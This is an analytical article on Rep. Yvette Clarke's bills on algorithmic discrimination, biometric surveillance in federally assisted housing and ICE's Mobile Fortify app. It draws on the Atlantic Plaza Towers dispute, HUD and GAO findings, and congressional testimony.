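The AI Civil Rights Act does not require equal results, and a company can defend unequal ones. But a landlord who had rejected 500 Black applicants could face claims of $15,000 each, or $7.5 million in total, and might decide that evening up the numbers was cheaper than going to court. Employers couldn't even up their numbers by setting a lower cutoff for one race, because federal law already forbids that. They would have to find a fairer measure or stop using the software. The pressure to even up results would depend mostly on how readily courts accepted honest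 justifications.

Some of Clarke's allies worry that the Algorithmic Accountability Act is too weak. Arisha Hatch of Color Of Change, a racial justice group that endorsed the 2022 version, called companies' audits of themselves "a first step" and said that prevention would be key. Clarke said in 2019 that she aimed to fix problems, and requiring companies to attempt a fix falls somewhat short of that. She has in effect accepted this criticism by also sponsoring the AI Civil Rights Act.

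### State laws and the bills' prospects

Both bills would leave stricter state laws in force. Clarke also opposed letting federal law override state AI laws, which is called preemption, in her statements for committee markups in December 2025 and March 2026, where members amend bills and vote on them.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticized Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. The order can't cancel a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a successful legal challenge.

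If Congress overrode state laws on the day it passed Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, tenants in states with stronger protections could lose them about four years before the federal duties began. If it overrode state laws without passing either of her bills, those tenants would have only the general civil rights laws to rely on.

H.R. 5511 went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 19 September 2025 and had gone no further by the end of August 2026, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). It had 30 cosponsors, all Democrats. H.R. 6356 went to the same committee and to Oversight and Government Reform, and had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025). It had 29 cosponsors, also all Democrats. Clarke would have to reintroduce both bills in the new Congress, where a Democratic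 House could at least give them a hearing. Any bill that passed both chambers would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

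## Why does she want facial recognition out of public housing, and does a ban follow?

Clarke argues that facial recognition makes too many mistakes with women and people of color for landlords to use it on tenants. Her cosponsors put more weight on the surveillance of poor tenants. That is a better reason for a permanent ban because it would still apply if the software made no mistakes. Congress has never passed her housing bill, and immigration agents now scan faces in the street with a phone app.

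### Atlantic Plaza Towers

Atlantic Plaza Towers is a privately owned complex of about 700 rent-stabilized apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. In July 2018 its landlord, Nelson Management Group, asked New York's state housing agency for permission to install facial recognition at the entrances. The tenants heard about it that fall from the agency, not the landlord, according to *Brooklyn Tenants File Legal Opposition to Landlord's Application*, an account by their lawyers at Legal Services NYC. Hundreds of tenants wrote to object.

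The landlord wanted to replace key fobs, which can be lost or copied, with facial recognition scanners, according to a newspaper report that Pulse Uganda reposted as *The landlord wants facial recognition in its rent-stabilized buildings. Why?*. Tenants called the scanners an invasion of privacy and doubted that the devices would recognize Black women. They also suspected that the landlord wanted to attract richer tenants, according to Brooklyn Eagle's *Brownsville tenants say facial recognition tech is a ploy for gentrification* (2019). The complex already had cameras, and tenants said managers sometimes used them to catch people breaking minor rules.

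In November 2019 the company's president, Robert Nelson, turned up unexpectedly at a tenants' meeting and said he was dropping the plan, according to Gothamist's *Brooklyn landlord does about face facial recognition plan*. The tenants had won, but no ruling barred other landlords from trying the same thing. Guerrero (August 2026) reported in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* that face and voice scans were appearing in New York homes and businesses, and that local lawmakers had proposed new limits.

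Clarke introduced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act in July 2019, during the dispute. In a release, her office called the tenants' protest the catalyst for the bill (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2019). However, the bill might not have helped them.

Rent stabilization is a state system, so it would not have brought the complex under a bill about federally assisted housing. But under the bill's 2025 wording, the ban applies to any building, even a privately owned one, that contains an apartment receiving assistance under Section 8, the federal program that includes housing vouchers. One tenant with a voucher would probably have been enough to stop the scanners in her building. Nelson Management advertised its experience with Section 8 properties, according to Brokelyn's *Landlord wants facial recognition for entry at rent-stabilized Brownsville apartments*, and at least one of the complex's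 700 households very likely had a voucher.

A state bill pending at the time would certainly have covered the complex because it applied to every residential landlord, according to Gothamist's *Congress To Consider Bill Banning Facial Recognition From Public Housing* (2019). Clarke's approach would also let landlords keep face-scanning doors by turning away tenants with vouchers, in places where that is legal.

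### What the bill would forbid

Clarke reintroduced the bill in 2021, 2023 and April 2025. The latest version, the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (H.R. 3060; U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), covers rental housing assisted under any of ten programs, including public housing, Section 8, and housing for elderly, disabled and homeless people. It leaves out buildings whose only federal help is a mortgage guarantee or the low-income housing tax credit, which helps pay for much of the country's new affordable housing.

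The bill applies to technology that identifies people by their faces, DNA, fingerprints, palm prints, irises or retinas, or by traits such as voice and gait that a device can pick up from a distance. It also applies to software that logs people's faces or movements to infer their emotions, associations, activities or location.

The ban is less absolute than Clarke's press releases suggest. The bill would bar owners from using the technology "for the purposes of surveillance", or in any other way that harms a tenant's fair access to affordable housing. A scanner that locked out Black women more often than other tenants would break the fairness rule. But one that worked equally well for everyone and kept no record of who came in might be legal. The bill doesn't define surveillance, and a landlord would surely argue that using a scanner only to unlock doors doesn't count.

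The bill sets no penalty and doesn't specify whether tenants could sue. The ban would start a year after enactment. Within that year, HUD would have to publish a report on any known use of the technology in covered housing over the previous five years, including why owners installed it, who lived there and how it affected them.

That report could contain little information. HUD said in its *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024) that it keeps no list of the housing agencies that use facial recognition and receives none of their data. HUD would have to ask the agencies in order to write a useful report.

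H.R. 3060 went to the House Financial Services Committee on 29 April 2025. The official record at GovInfo (2025) showed no committee action after that as of April 2026, and the bill will lapse in January like her other two. The National Low Income Housing Coalition endorsed it, though its *Representatives Clarke (D-NY), Pressley (D-MA), and Tlaib Introduce Bill* (2025) acknowledged that the technology may improve security.

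### What HUD has done

HUD took a smaller step in April 2023, when it barred housing agencies from spending its Emergency Safety and Security Grants on automated surveillance and facial recognition. The restriction didn't affect cameras the agencies had already bought, according to Multifamily Dive, and they could still buy the technology with other HUD money. HUD can change a grant notice without asking Congress. It revised this one in May 2025, according to *ESSG Deadline Extended* (2025), from the housing directors' association PHADA.

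In September 2023 a senior HUD official, Richard Monocchio, wrote to housing agencies about surveillance more generally. Monocchio (2023) reported "verified instances" of agencies over-monitoring residents and taking punitive action against them. He told agencies to use surveillance only to identify threats to residents' safety, and not to end tenancies over minor offenses.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found this advice too vague. GAO interviewed ten public housing agencies for *Rental Housing* (2025), and all ten wanted more direction on facial recognition. Six were unsure about consent, including whether putting up a sign was enough and what to do if a tenant refused. HUD initially said it had no plans to write more guidance. By December 2025 it had changed its mind, but GAO noted that it gave no date.

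### Accuracy and surveillance

Clarke has usually begun her case for the bill with accuracy. In an April 2025 release, she called facial recognition "too inaccurate and too defective" for Americans to trust (Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke, 2025). In 2019 she also asked for safeguards on how landlords store and share the data, and said Congress could discuss using biometrics in public housing only after dealing with bias and privacy. That sounds more like a case for a moratorium than for a permanent ban.

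Accuracy is also a slightly awkward argument against facial recognition at doors, because the largest racial gaps are in false matches, which let strangers in. Suppose a scanner compares each visitor with 1,500 enrolled residents, at the error rates in the earlier example of a police search. A stranger would have about a 1.5% chance of getting in if everyone involved belongs to group A, and about a 14% chance if everyone belongs to group B. The software's worst bias would therefore make Black tenants' buildings less secure, which is unfair but different from locking them out. Lockouts happen when the scanner fails to recognize a resident, and the racial gaps in those errors are generally smaller, though poor lighting can widen them.

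Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, who have cosponsored every version, also say that the technology is biased, but they emphasize what landlords and police would do with it. Pressley said in 2019 that vulnerable communities were already being "policed, profiled, and punished". Tlaib pointed to Project Green Light, a Detroit police program that used facial recognition and was expanding into HUD-funded housing in her district. She said in a release from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2023) that HUD's money should not be "fueling the overcriminalization of marginalized communities".

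Some evidence suggests that landlords would use the technology this way. The Washington Post found 13 cities that had bought cameras capable of facial recognition with HUD grants, according to Multifamily Dive. Seven did not plan to use that feature. The other six planned to use it to look for people banned from the property, help the police or, in Cincinnati, search for lease violations.

More accurate software would make this problem worse. If a lease lets guests stay for 14 nights and the tenant's brother stays for 21 after losing his apartment, a guard might not notice, but an accurate camera could give the manager a list of every time he came in. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar point about the police in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025), arguing that the technology is too dangerous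 in their hands "whether it is fully accurate or not".

A housing manager could reply that the tenant agreed to the lease and that other families are waiting for an apartment. That is a fair reply when the violation is serious, but Monocchio's letter told agencies not to evict people for minor violations, and a system that catches every small breach makes such evictions tempting. Eviction is also worse for poor tenants, who may have nowhere else they can afford.

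The surveillance argument also applies to ordinary cameras, which Clarke's bill doesn't cover. In August 2026, public housing tenants in New York sued the city's police and housing authority over police access to cameras in their buildings, according to City Limits' *NYCHA Tenants Sue Over Police Access to Surveillance Cameras* (2026). The police call the arrangement a vital crime-fighting tool. The bill probably wouldn't stop officers from running a face search at the station on footage from an ordinary camera, because it covers only technology that an owner uses or authorizes in the building or on its grounds.

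### Why ban fingerprints as well?

Clarke's complaint that facial recognition is biased doesn't explain why the bill also covers fingerprints. Fingerprint readers aren't much use for following people around either, because people have to touch them. They can record when each tenant comes home, but so can many key fobs.

There are two better reasons. A tenant can lend a fob to her sister or a home health aide, but she can't lend her fingerprint, so a fingerprint lock gives the landlord much more control over who visits. And if hackers steal the data, the landlord can replace a fob but not a fingerprint. These are good reasons not to force fingerprint locks on tenants, but weaker reasons to forbid a lock that a tenant has chosen and that keeps no central record. The bill's wording might allow such a lock anyway.

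### The case for biometric doors

All ten housing agencies that GAO interviewed said facial recognition can make housing safer, as did three of the four industry associations. It can keep out people who have no right to be in the building. A face is harder to copy than a fob, and tenants don't have to remember to carry one. Some tenants may want this, and public housing residents have as much reason as anyone to care who gets into their building.

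But these were opinions from a small group that GAO did not select to be representative, and its report gives no figures showing that crime fell. A scanner also doesn't stop an intruder who follows a resident through the door. At Atlantic Plaza Towers, tenants said they were already under 24-hour surveillance, so any extra security would have had to come from the scanners alone.

A milder law could require testing, as Clarke's other bills do, and let tenants keep their fobs. In 2019, one Queens landlord proposed making face entry optional. Keeping fobs would deal with most of the accuracy problem, because a tenant whom the scanner didn't recognize could still get in. It would do less about surveillance, since a camera that scans for enrolled tenants also captures everyone else. And a tenant who depends on her landlord for a subsidized apartment may not feel free to refuse face entry.

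A ban on compulsory face scanning follows fairly easily from the surveillance argument. A ban on voluntary scanning is harder to justify in principle, but it may be sensible while HUD doesn't know who uses the technology and housing agencies don't know what counts as consent. The bill would be easier to enforce if it banned named devices, because inspectors can see a scanner more easily than they can judge its purpose.

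### Faces at the border

Clarke raised the surveillance argument herself at a July 2022 hearing on Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which uses facial recognition to check international travelers. She called the technology "one of the most problematic biometrics to implement" because of privacy and the risk of surveillance, and asked whether CBP should keep investing in it if it was highly accurate only in ideal conditions (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Assessing CBP's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, transcript, 2022).

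Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, answered that inaccuracy was one reason not to use facial recognition, but "not the only reason", because the algorithms would improve. He was more worried that the government was turning passport photographs into a universal ID, which it could check without people's knowledge or consent.

Clarke asked about more private and secure alternatives. Scott mentioned fingerprints and irises, and called fingerprints "pretty accurate". He said CBP had chosen faces largely because it was easy, which would also make the system easy to expand. If CBP had to use faces, he wanted it to compare each traveler only with their passport photograph, a method that needs no central database.

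She also worried that citizens didn't know they could opt out, or were afraid of what would happen if they did. Rebecca Gambler of GAO said CBP's notices should explain the alternative screening and make clear that refusing has no consequences.

The case for facial recognition is stronger at an airport than at an apartment building. Daniel Tanciar, a former CBP official who had moved to a facial recognition company, testified that the technology had caught more than 950 people using someone else's documents. That is about one in every 100,000 travelers it had processed, but border officers have good reason to look for them. He also said that people can make mistakes in 30 to 40% of difficult face comparisons, compared with less than 3% for software. When the software fails to recognize a departing passenger, an airline employee checks her passport, but a tenant locked out at night may have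 nobody there to check her ID.

Tanciar also said that CBP's program was "not surveillance", because it photographed people openly in places where they already had to show identification. That was a reasonable defense of the program as it stood in 2022.

### The DHS letter and Mobile Fortify

In late 2025 DHS, which includes CBP, proposed a rule to collect more biometric data from people in the immigration and naturalization system and to reuse it more widely. Clarke led a letter against the proposal, which she and 48 other members of Congress signed. The December release from the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) quotes their objection that DHS gave no meaningful detail on how it would secure the data, how long it would keep the data or who could see it. They also mentioned bias, but most of their objections would apply even if the software were flawless.

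They also cited an earlier breach of data from a CBP facial recognition pilot. At the 2022 hearing, a Republican member said 184,000 images were stolen. DHS was free to refuse the letter's request to reconsider, and it is unclear whether the letter affected the rule.

Scott's warning about expansion has held up well. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents now use Mobile Fortify, a phone app, to photograph a person's face or fingerprints, identify them and check whether they are in the country legally. According to *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, a fact sheet from the House Committee on Homeland Security Democrats, ICE deployed the app while it was still in beta testing, and the app relies on CBP systems that include the airport face-matching service. That service checked travelers who were already showing their passports, and it now helps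 agents identify people on the street.

In January 2026 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill to restrict the app, with Clarke as an original cosponsor. The *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give DHS 30 days to write rules limiting Mobile Fortify and similar apps to ports of entry, such as airports and border crossings. DHS could not share the apps with other agencies and would have to disable any copies already on non-DHS devices.

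DHS would also have to destroy the photographs and fingerprints of US citizens that it had collected with the apps. It could keep new ones taken at ports of entry for no more than 12 hours. The bill doesn't extend these protections to noncitizens, although agents use the app mainly to find them.

Clarke used the accuracy argument to support the bill, calling the app an "untested, untrustworthy technology with proven biases". Bias and poor testing are serious concerns when a false match could put a citizen in detention. But the bill would apply however well the app performed, so it fits Scott's argument better than hers.

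Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE’s use of mobile facial recognition* predicted that Republican opposition would probably keep the bill in committee. The bill has not become law, and it too will lapse in January.

Use of the app has grown. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that the app played an "integral role" in an immigration campaign in Minnesota early that year. Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, but that figure doesn't show how many involved a face scan.

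Local police are getting the technology too. CBP offered them a related app, Mobile Identify, until December 2025. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) reported that by June 2026 ICE was planning to give a replacement to more than 1,200 local departments in 32 states. Some local officers already had access that month, according to Anderson's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). Thompson's bill would forbid DHS from sharing any "successor applications", which would probably include the replacement.
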